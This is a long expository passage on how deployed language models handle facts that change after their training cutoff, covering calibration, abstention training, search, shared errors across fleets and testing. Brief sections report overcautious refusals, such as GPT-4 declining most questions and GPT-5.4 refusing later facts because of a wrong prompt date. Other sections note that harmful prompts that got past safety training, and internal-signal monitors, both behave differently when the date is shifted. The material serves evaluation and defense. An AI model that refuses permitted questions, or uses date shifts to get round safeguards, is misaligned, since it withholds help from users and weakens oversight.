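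The predictor estimated only about 65% of durations to within three years, which is a wide margin for facts that last four or five years. It did not use the date each fact became true, and it could not detect when a kind of fact had begun to change faster. Zhang and Choi give the world's tallest building as an example.

### Training on dated text

A model could also learn from its training text how quickly facts change, if each document came with a date. For *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a version of T5 on news from 2010 to 2018 with a short label, such as "year: 2014", before each passage. They trained a comparison model on the same news without the labels.

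The labels help because fewer than 4% of the sentences mention a year in that range. When the text describes several people as head of the same organization, a model without labels tends to pick the one with the most coverage. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the comparison model answered Janet Yellen, who had left in 2018, while the model with labels answered Jerome Powell.

The researchers then changed the year in the question to years as late as 2029 and measured the models' confidence in the answers that had been right in 2018. Both models became less confident as the year moved forward. In the model with labels, confidence fell faster for facts that had already changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. This roughly matches the survival formula, without anyone having to supply the durations.

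Dhingra and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 86 handwritten questions about the future. Both models spread their predictions more widely for the next location of a basketball event than for the location of a landmark. An older version of T5 without the extra training on news was equally confident whatever the year. They acknowledge that the set is small and that their measure mixes the model's uncertainty with the number of possible answers.

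Neither model could predict facts that changed after its training. Dated training makes a model's confidence depend on the year, so the method works only if the date line is correct. If the line is frozen at July 2024, every copy will be as confident as it should have been that month.

### Tests that reward guessing

Training for uncertainty also has to overcome the incentive to guess that ordinary tests create. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever p is above zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used tests that grade this way, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Developers compete on such tests, so they have a reason to favor training that encourages guessing.

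In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI researchers argue that this is an important reason why models state falsehoods confidently. They propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions of ordinary tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and a model that is 70% sure should answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the same model should decline. Because the instructions state the target, one model can do well at every level of caution if it estimates p accurately.

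Test answers to questions about the present can also go out of date. A test written in 2024 may still count the 2024 answer as correct in 2026, so a model that gives the outdated answer scores a point, while one that warns of a likely change may get nothing. Confidence targets don't fix this. Somebody has to keep the answers up to date, as researchers did with the 2021 answers.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

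These figures cover facts in general, not specifically those that change over time. They suggest that a developer can make a strong model that seldom guesses, but this may offer little protection against outdated answers. A model that learned a minister's name from thousands of pages isn't guessing when it repeats the name after the minister resigns. Its answer was well supported but is now out of date, and the model can recognize this only by allowing for the time since its training cutoff.

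### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of rewarding a model only for answering or declining, a developer can have it state a probability and score that probability. With the Brier score, a model that states q loses (1 − q)² points if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. When the true probability is p, the average loss is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the probability the model states, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. For a fact that has a 0.70 chance of still holding, the average loss is 0.21 if the model states 0.70 and 0.30 if it states 1.00.

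A simpler approach, used in *R-Tuning* (2024), is to find the training questions that the model answers incorrectly and teach it to express uncertainty about them.

That procedure can't be applied directly to facts that go out of date. When the developer trains the model, most of the facts that will expire over the next year are still true. The model answers questions about them correctly, so the procedure would teach it to be sure of those answers. The developer can't label the facts that will change, because nobody knows yet which ones will.

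One way around this is to train on a period whose answers are already known. A developer could take a model with a cutoff in early 2024, ask it questions dated mid-2025 and score its stated probabilities against the mid-2025 answers. This could teach the model how often each kind of fact changes. Later models could then receive the same training, based on their own cutoffs. It is unclear whether what a model learns this way would carry over to a new period and new subjects, and the evidence from a related task is discouraging.

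### When training to abstain fails to generalize

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models to decline questions about time that have no answer. GPT-4o, for example, named Pierre Fabre when asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, a question with no correct answer. The researchers used TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions, each with a long document. These questions are about past periods, so the skill is related to, but not the same as, judging whether a fact still holds today.

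Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They had a stronger OpenAI model write out its reasoning and kept about 3,200 examples with correct answers. They trained the small model to imitate these, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The model earned a reward of 1 for correctly declining a question. For questions that had an answer, it earned up to 2, depending on how closely its answer matched the correct one. It earned nothing for declining a question that had an answer or for answering one it should have declined. It could also earn a small bonus for using the right format.

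With the document supplied, the trained model gave exactly the right response to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 40.0% and 30.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did slightly better than the trained model on both sets.

Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to decline when it should on the easier questions, but on the harder ones, which use vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s", it made the model answer far more questions that had no answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that guessing was easier to learn on the harder questions than recognizing that no answer existed.

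How often the model declined to answer also depended heavily on the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. It rarely declined at the original 12.4%, but declined every question when the share was raised to 50%.

The reward probably explains both results. If u is the share of unanswerable questions and s is the model's average reward on the others, always answering earns (1 − u)s and always declining earns u. With u at 12.4%, always declining earns more only if s is below 0.14. With u at 50%, it earns more whenever s is below 1. The corresponding scores averaged about 0.2 on the easier test before training and 1.0 after it, so with u at 50%, a half-trained model could easily have earned more by declining everything. Subtracting points for wrong answers, as the OpenAI researchers proposed, would tie the choice to answer or decline more closely to the model's confidence in each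 answer.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on other subjects. This table shows how often the models declined unanswerable questions about everyday situations (HellaSwag), general knowledge (MMLU) and short reading passages (SQuAD), before and after training on the easier TimeQA questions. The percentages come from the counts the researchers report.

| Model | Training | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD |
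|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 15% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | imitation | 18% | 12% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | imitation | 14% | 17% | 69% |

In the imitation rows, the models learned from the correct TimeQA responses without written reasoning. That training carried over fairly well to the larger model but also led to more needless refusals. With reinforcement learning, the smaller model almost stopped declining questions. The untrained model's 83% overstates its skill, because it also declined 1,047 SQuAD questions that had answers. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly declined only 4 but answered 1,520 of the 1,531 questions it should have declined.

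A developer who used this method to improve answers about time could therefore remove the model's caution on other subjects without noticing, unless they also tested those subjects. These models are very small, and larger ones may generalize better.

### Too much caution

A model can also learn to decline too many questions. In 2023, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4 the questions they had used to test their own systems, and it declined 86% of them. It declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, so few of the answers it gave were to such questions. But it also declined 79% of the questions whose answers had not changed. The current guess rates suggest that at least some newer models decline too few.

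A wrong cutoff date in the prompt can bring the problem back. When OpenAI's hidden prompt gave GPT-5.4 a cutoff of June 2024, dmarkin found that the model cited that date and refused to "state reliably" any later facts. Another user got the same model to report news from as late as June 2025 without search. The rule was sensible but the date was false, so every copy that followed the prompt would have withheld facts it had learned.

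When many copies of a model refuse the same question, the refusals can also cause harm, though usually less than shared wrong answers do. If a million people ask about a deadline and every copy tells them to check elsewhere, the agency's website may get a sudden surge of visitors, and some people will give up. When the model's stored answer is probably still right, giving it with a specific warning is usually better than refusing.

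### Calibrated on average, wrong on the day

Copies of a model can all be wrong at the same time even if their belief about the date is calibrated. In the example with 18 months of use, a model that gives 2027 a probability of 67% is calibrated over the whole period. But every copy that has to act on a single year will choose 2027, and will be wrong during the first three months and the last three.

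A fixed assumption about the date can also miscalibrate a model's confidence in facts. Suppose a model has no date line and always assumes that 17 months have passed since its cutoff. It gives every fact with a mean life of 4 years a 0.70 probability of still being true. About 83% of those facts still hold nine months after the cutoff, so every copy is too cautious, but only 59% hold after 25 months, when every copy is too confident. If people ask a million questions a day about such facts, a probability of 0.70 implies 300,000 outdated answers a day. The actual number would be about 170,000 at nine months and 406,000 at 25 months.

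An error about the date shifts the model's confidence in every changeable fact in the same direction, so asking about more subjects does not average it out. Errors about individual facts can partly offset each other in the day's total, as when one minister resigns and another stays. Adding a date line to the prompt removes most of the date error with almost no effort, so the model's trained estimate of the date is most useful as a fallback for copies that lack one.

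Calibration does not help much with any one fact either. If the minister has resigned, every copy that gives the old name with 70% confidence is wrong. The stated confidence is still useful because users can see there is a real chance that the name is out of date, which gives them a reason to check.

### Thresholds that every copy crosses together

A rule for when to search can also make all the copies change their behavior at about the same time. In the cost example, the copies switch from giving a warning to searching about 17 months after the cutoff for facts that stay true for 4 years on average. If the fleet answers a million questions a day and a fifth of them concern such facts, 200,000 answers a day start to depend on the search engine at about the same time. The mean error rate should fall, but a search outage or a misleading page would then affect many more answers than it would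 have a month earlier.

Real facts have a wide range of lifetimes, so the change would normally be more gradual. It would happen in steps if a model sorted facts into a few classes, as Zhang and Choi's predictor did. An operator could smooth the steps by having each copy search with a probability that rises as its confidence falls. This does little harm near the threshold, where the options are almost equally good. At a confidence of 0.65, the loss is 0.225 for a warning and 0.2 for a search. However, two users with the same question might get different treatment.

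A misplaced threshold is more serious than a sudden step. If training leads the model to treat a certain kind of rule as lasting 50 years when it lasts 5, every copy will keep answering without a caveat for years after the rule has probably changed. Developers can look for such mistakes by comparing the model's confidence with how many facts of each kind have changed since the cutoff.

### Believing news that never happened

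Some models have rejected true reports of surprising events because they did not allow for changes since training. Training them to accept that the world may have changed in unexpected ways can correct this, but a model that learns to accept any claim about events after its cutoff will also accept fabricated ones, and so will every copy of it.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested how models treat fake news articles about events after their cutoffs. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5 and three smaller models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 92% to 100% of the fakes, but they also flagged 46% of the genuine passages overall, with rates from 20% to 68%.

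Suspicion at this level has little practical use. If one article in a hundred is fake, only about 2% of the articles the models flag will be fake, and a product that discarded every flagged article would lose nearly half its genuine news.

When asked to forecast, the models followed the fabricated articles and cited the invented events as their reasons. They could express doubt when asked directly, but the articles still influenced their predictions.

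A model without any news can still reject some false claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 800 invented claims about eight events that happened after its cutoff and asked it to judge each claim and name the basis for its judgment. The model reported no reliable basis 55% to 63% of the time for claims about the Paris Olympics, the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore and two political subjects, but only 17% of the time for claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum.

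The difference makes sense because conspiracy theories about the forum are much older than the model, so it could reject a claim that the forum implants microchips without news from 2024. A plausible false detail about the bridge, however, contradicts nothing the model has learned. The exact shares may be unreliable because they rely on the model's own explanations, but they suggest that copies are most vulnerable to plausible false claims about new events.

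An earlier test, reported in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), fits this pattern. GPT-4o and GLM readily rejected false stories about well-known people, such as one in which the late basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoined his old team, but they were much less certain about unlikely recent events. Retrieving documents helped, though the models still could not assess a significant share of the claims. A model should be uncertain about a claim if nobody has published anything about it.

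Anthropic's instruction to neither confirm nor deny unverified claims about events after the model's cutoff is a reasonable compromise, but it makes the model unhelpful about events it should acknowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for more than two weeks because of American export controls. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so under the general rule it could not have confirmed the suspension without search. Anthropic added a notice describing the suspension to Opus 5's prompt, with an instruction not to deny it. This works well for one important event, but every copy of the model will repeat any mistake in the notice.

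Training could mix true and invented reports of events after the cutoff, because a model trained only on true reports would learn to believe everything and one trained only on hoaxes would learn to deny real news. The reward should also depend on the available evidence, so that the model learns to remain uncertain about a report when it has only a user's word for it.

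## Combining the remedies and measuring what remains shared

Most products that answer questions about the present need several remedies, because each one depends on the others. A model can't estimate how old its knowledge is without today's date, and without that estimate it has little reason to search for a rule it already seems to know.

### One question through the chain

In June 2025, a safety officer asks an assistant whether a factory worker with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needs intervention. The model's knowledge ends in October 2023, four months before the European Union set its limit at that level.

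The prompt contains today's date and the model's cutoff, so the model can calculate that 20 months have passed since the cutoff. If workplace safety limits last 20 years on average, the limit in its training data has a 92% chance of still being in force. In the earlier example, the model should search if this chance is below 92.5% and a wrong answer is four times as harmful as usual. It therefore searches with "2025" in the query, finds the 2024 rule, identifies it as newer than its training data and bases its answer on the rule.

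A wrong date line causes an error early in this chain that affects the later steps. If the date is frozen at July 26, 2024, the model calculates that only nine months have passed, estimates a 96% chance that the old thresholds are still current, and gives them with a warning instead of searching. With no date line and a default year of 2023, it gives the old thresholds without a warning. Even a correct date may not be enough, because the small models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested could state the year given in the prompt while using verb tenses that fit another year.

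If search is down, a warning is the next best choice. Its expected loss in the example is 0.21, compared with 0.20 for a working search and 0.32 for a plain answer. The officer learns that the model's information ends in October 2023 and that the model could not check for changes. Every officer who asks during the outage still gets the wrong thresholds, but each has a reason to look at the agency's website. The warning works only if the search tool reports the failure instead of returning an empty list.

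A refresh shortens the gap, but it can make the model search less. Suppose the developer had moved the cutoff to June 2024. The model would count 12 months, put the chance at 95% and give a warning instead of searching. That is fine if it learned the new limit. But training data contains little about the last months before a cutoff, so the model may still recall the old limit. In that case, the refresh would have replaced a correct answer from search with an outdated answer and a warning. Searching for every safety limit would prevent this.

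### A lower average and a worse bad day

In an invented example, a fleet without search gets 10% of time-sensitive questions wrong every day. With search, it gets 2% wrong on normal days and 12% wrong on one day in 100, when the search service fails or returns misleading pages. The error rate on that day exceeds 10% because the developer, relying on search, has removed some of the model's warnings and refusals.

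The mean error rate with search is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 12% = 2.1%. If the fleet answers a million such questions a day, errors fall from 100,000 a day to an average of 21,000, but the worst day has 120,000.

Search is still much better in nearly every case. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, so that twice as many errors in a day do four times the harm, search reduces the average harm by about 95%. Search would be worse only if some system failed at a threshold between 100,000 and 120,000 errors. For example, a helpline that can handle 110,000 confused callers a day would be overloaded one day in 100 with search and never without it.

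A second search source can make the bad days milder or rarer, depending on how the operator uses it. The table assumes each source fails independently on one day in 100.

| Arrangement | Normal day | Bad days | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 10% | none | 10% | almost 0 |
| One source | 2% | 12% on one day in 100 | 2.1% | 1.0 points |
| Two sources, half the traffic each | 2% | 7% on about one day in 50, 12% on one day in 10,000 | 2.1% | 0.7 points |
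| Two sources, one as a backup | 2% | 12% on one day in 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.1 points |

Splitting the traffic between two sources roughly doubles the number of bad days and halves the extra errors on most of them, leaving the average number of errors unchanged. A backup works better in theory, but the software has to detect a failure before it can switch. That is easy when a service returns errors and hard when it returns plausible pages with an old tax rate. Splitting helps in both cases, so an operator might split the traffic and also let each half switch to the other source during an outage.

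The result depends heavily on the two sources being independent. If a tenth of each source's failures have a shared cause, such as an outage at a common hosting company, both sources fail on about one day in 930 instead of one in 10,000.

### How much different models help

An operator could also split traffic between models from different developers. Kim and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their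 wrong answers matched, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs, so splitting traffic may help less as models improve.

This also makes one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this problem in software security, and it carries over to questions about the present. Let b be the chance that the first model gets a question wrong and t the chance that the checker then misses the error. Both vary from question to question. If the two fail independently on any given question, the share of errors that get past both is

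mean(b) × mean(t) + covariance(b, t).

Suppose one question in ten concerns a fact that changed after both models' cutoffs. On those questions, the first model is wrong 90% of the time and the checker misses 90% of its errors. On the rest, both rates are 2%. Multiplying the two average rates gives an estimate that about 1.2% of answers will be uncaught errors. The true figure is 8.1%, because the checker misses most errors on the same questions that the first model usually gets wrong.

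Ghanem also lists what two models may share, including training data, ancestry, training methods, tools and search sources. Switching vendors addresses only some of these. A program that computes ages and deadlines from a calendar is a more independent check because it has no training data, though it will repeat an error in the date line.

Ghanem draws on two studies of programs written by AI. Programs suit this kind of research because testers can run them on very many inputs and grade every result automatically.

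*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program, but with AI agents writing it, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

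The researchers then let every group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting easily removes an error that only one program makes, but it did much less against the common mistake. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 inputs on average. That is close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that most of these groups had the same fault.

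Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming problems and 12 models. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain, even though the model picked its words partly at random. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. This suggests that asking several copies in a fleet the same question in different words is a weak safeguard.

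However, the five programs from one model were right more often overall (94%) than the mixed groups (91%), probably because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the screening. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore lower overall accuracy.

### Why pairs of models are not enough

Researchers usually summarize shared error by comparing models two at a time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that these comparisons can't show how often a whole group is wrong together.

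Comparing models two at a time does not show how often all of them fail together. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with any two both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. At least two patterns of error fit these rates. In the first, either all three models are wrong or exactly one is, with the four possible cases equally likely. In the second, either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely cases. All three models fail together 25% of the time in the first pattern, which is also how often a majority vote is wrong. In the second, they never all fail together, but a majority vote is wrong 75% of the time.

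Chen measured this with 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all the models got the same 17 wrong (5.2%), so no method that picks one of their answers can get those problems right. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on about 2% of problems. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A tester should also check such problems by hand, because a faulty answer key would make every model appear wrong.

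Choosing the right model for each question was also difficult. In a test with 15 models, Chen gave GPT-5 mini a description of each model's strengths and had it choose one for each question, but it chose the same model every time.

Choosing models whose responses differ in structure can help reduce shared errors a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how similar two models' responses were in structure by how much smaller the responses became when a program compressed them together, after correcting for length and the characters used. Models with less similar responses chose the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated tests, though the relationship was modest.

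They then picked groups of five models whose responses differed most by this measure and had each group vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more right answers. Differences in what the responses meant were a poorer guide. An operator could use this measure to choose backup models without test questions with known answers, but should expect it to prevent about one wrong answer in ten.

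None of these studies tested facts that change over time. For those facts, the value of mixing models depends on the kind of error. Mixing works well against date sensitivity, which differs between models, but does almost nothing when a rule changed after every model's cutoff. For example, if a rule changed in August 2026, a vote among Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash without search would return the old rule. If the rule changed between their cutoffs, mixing could help, but a majority vote might still reject the new rule if only one model was trained on it, so it would be better to search when the models disagree.

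### The choice of baseline

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that claims about excessive agreement depend on what the researcher counts as independent. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and err independently, they should both be wrong on 1%. But if half the questions are so easy that neither model misses any, and each model misses 20% of the hard half at random, both are wrong on 2% of all questions. That is twice the expected rate, even though the models' errors on the hard questions are independent.

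Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, adding an estimate of each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

Their method has the opposite weakness, so they don't conclude that shared error is an illusion. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so when every model makes the same mistake, the question looks hard. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies, which got some of the same questions right. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent.

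Their objection matters most for deciding whether another model would help, and less for measuring the risk to users. A million wrong answers about a lead limit do the same harm whether we attribute them to the models or to the question. Questions about outdated facts are hard because the facts changed after training, so adjusting for difficulty would hide the effect an operator needs to know about. An operator should therefore report the unadjusted share of copies that were wrong together, which needs no baseline, and state the baseline whenever a report calls that share higher than expected.

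### Changing a fleet in steps

New weights usually go through weeks of testing, but a change to a system prompt, a search setting or a cutoff line can reach every copy in seconds. Such rapid changes can be dangerous. InfoQ (2026) reports that faulty settings at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes on November 18, 2025, and affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for 25 minutes on December 5.

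Cloudflare explained that both changes had spread through a system built for speed, with no test along the way. Fast changes are useful in an emergency, but the company said it rarely needs them. It decided to release settings the way it releases software, in steps, with health checks and automatic rollback. In May 2026 it reported that the work was complete. However, according to Cloudflare (2026), a change from the same program, meant to replace a risky manual task, started an outage on February 20.

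Releasing a change in steps catches only faults that appear during the release. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of an outage in its cloud services that June. Google had released new code region by region, starting on May 29, and found no problem because nothing triggered the faulty part until a policy change on June 12. A release in steps could miss a fault tied to a future date in the same way, which is another reason to run tests with later dates.

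An operator can't change the date line in stages, because some copies would have the wrong date. Instead, the operator can run a short set of tests each evening with the next day's date and compare the answers with those given for the current date.

Recovery also needs planning. A copy of Google's report, posted on the status page of the booking company Ventrata, describes how servers that restarted together overloaded a database they all needed. The servers lacked randomized exponential backoff, in which each server waits a random time before retrying and the range of possible waits grows after every failure. The problem took up to about two hours and 40 minutes to resolve in one large region.

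The same could happen to a fleet whose saved search results all expire at midnight. If a million copies request new results within ten seconds, the search service gets 100,000 requests a second. Adding random delays spread over an hour reduces this to about 280 a second, but some copies then use yesterday's results for up to an hour longer.

Releasing a fix in steps also delays its benefits. If a fix removes 20,000 wrong answers a day and the operator rolls it out evenly over two days, users get about 20,000 wrong answers that an immediate release would have prevented. A correction to one fact may justify a faster release than a new search system, if the operator can reverse the correction quickly.

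Rollback should cover prompts, search settings and saved pages as well as weights. Restoring a prompt saved last month with the date already filled in would give every copy last month's date, so the saved version should contain an instruction to insert the current date instead.

To trace an error afterwards, an operator needs to know what the model read. A useful log records the date line, the stated cutoff, the model version, whether search worked, and which documents each answer used. It also includes a saved copy of each document, because web pages change. When somebody finds a false page, the operator can identify the answers that relied on it and perhaps notify the users. Even researchers seldom keep such records. Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven widely used systems for testing models fixed the date by default or recorded it as a separate item in the results.

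### Testing for shared failure

To measure a shared failure, testers should cause it themselves by asking the same questions under different conditions, rather than wait for it to happen. If search fails on one day in 100, a 30-day trial has a 74% chance of including no failures.

| Condition | What testers change | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted dates | Use tomorrow's date, next January, a year ahead, an old frozen date and no date | Answers that change when they shouldn't, or don't change when they should |
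| Search off | Return an error message in one run and an empty list in another | Outdated answers without a warning |
| Outdated page | Add an old page to a saved collection of current ones | Answers that repeat the old fact |
| Events after the cutoff | Ask about recent changes, facts that have not changed and events that have not happened | Old answers, needless doubt and invented outcomes |

Testers who shift the date also need to know how much answers vary when the date stays the same. They can measure this by rerunning the questions with another batch size or on different hardware. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and found that changing the date affected accuracy somewhat more than changing the batch size, numerical precision or processor type.

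Date tests should cover safety behavior as well as factual questions. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 prompts that had got past the safety training of Llama-3.2-3B on one date. When they tried the prompts on eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, about 54% failed on at least one date, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. A developer who tests a harmful prompt on a single day may therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

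They also tested monitors that read the model's internal signals to detect harmful prompts. With the date set to mid-December 2024 or mid-January, the monitors missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% on the date used to set them up. The model is small, but this is one of the clearest examples of a date weakening a safeguard in one direction. Every copy with the same monitor would be affected on the same day.

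Testing very unlikely dates is less urgent. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive date from any year and found one in the year 3846 that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's exam score by 36.5 percentage points. The Llama models' failures on such dates were mostly refusals to answer, often because of doubts about the date.

Testers should keep the outdated page in a closed collection, because planting it on the public web could mislead real users and because live search results change between runs. They should ask each question with and without the old page, then ask again after giving the page a newer displayed date. The last run shows whether the model relies more on the date than on the content.

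Evaluators need new questions about events after the cutoff for each new model, because it will have learned the answers to some of the old ones. Questions about facts that have not changed show whether a model has become more cautious only by doubting everything.

### Reporting the share wrong at once

The mean error rate doesn't show whether copies fail at random or all fail on the same questions. Testers can find out by running each question many times with the product's normal settings. If a question has w wrong answers in n runs, the chance that a second copy is wrong when the first is comes to

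Σ w(w − 1) / [(n − 1) × Σ w],

where the sums run over all the questions. Twenty runs are enough to be useful. If all 20 are wrong, testers can be 95% confident that at least 86% of copies would get that question wrong. They should report this chance beside the mean, along with the share of questions on which nearly all copies failed. Common questions should count for more, because an error in one reaches more people.

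The tests also provide the error rates for the shared-cause formula, a with search off and b with search on. The remaining value, q, is how often the search service fails, which an operator can find in the service's records. An operator who measures error rates of 12% and 2%, and finds that search failed on one day in 100, can calculate the spread in the worked example without waiting a year to observe it.

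Some faults need testing together because testing each alone would miss their combined effect. With search off, a model may warn that its answer is old if it has the correct date, but give the same answer without a warning if the date is frozen. Asking 500 questions 20 times under each of the four combinations of search on or off and date correct or frozen takes 40,000 answers, which is 4% of one day's traffic in the example.

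The operator can then set one limit for the mean and another for the worst single failure. With limits of 3% and 10%, the fleet with one search source would meet the first limit, with a mean of 2.1%, but exceed the second on the day it reached 12%. Either arrangement with two sources would meet both limits.
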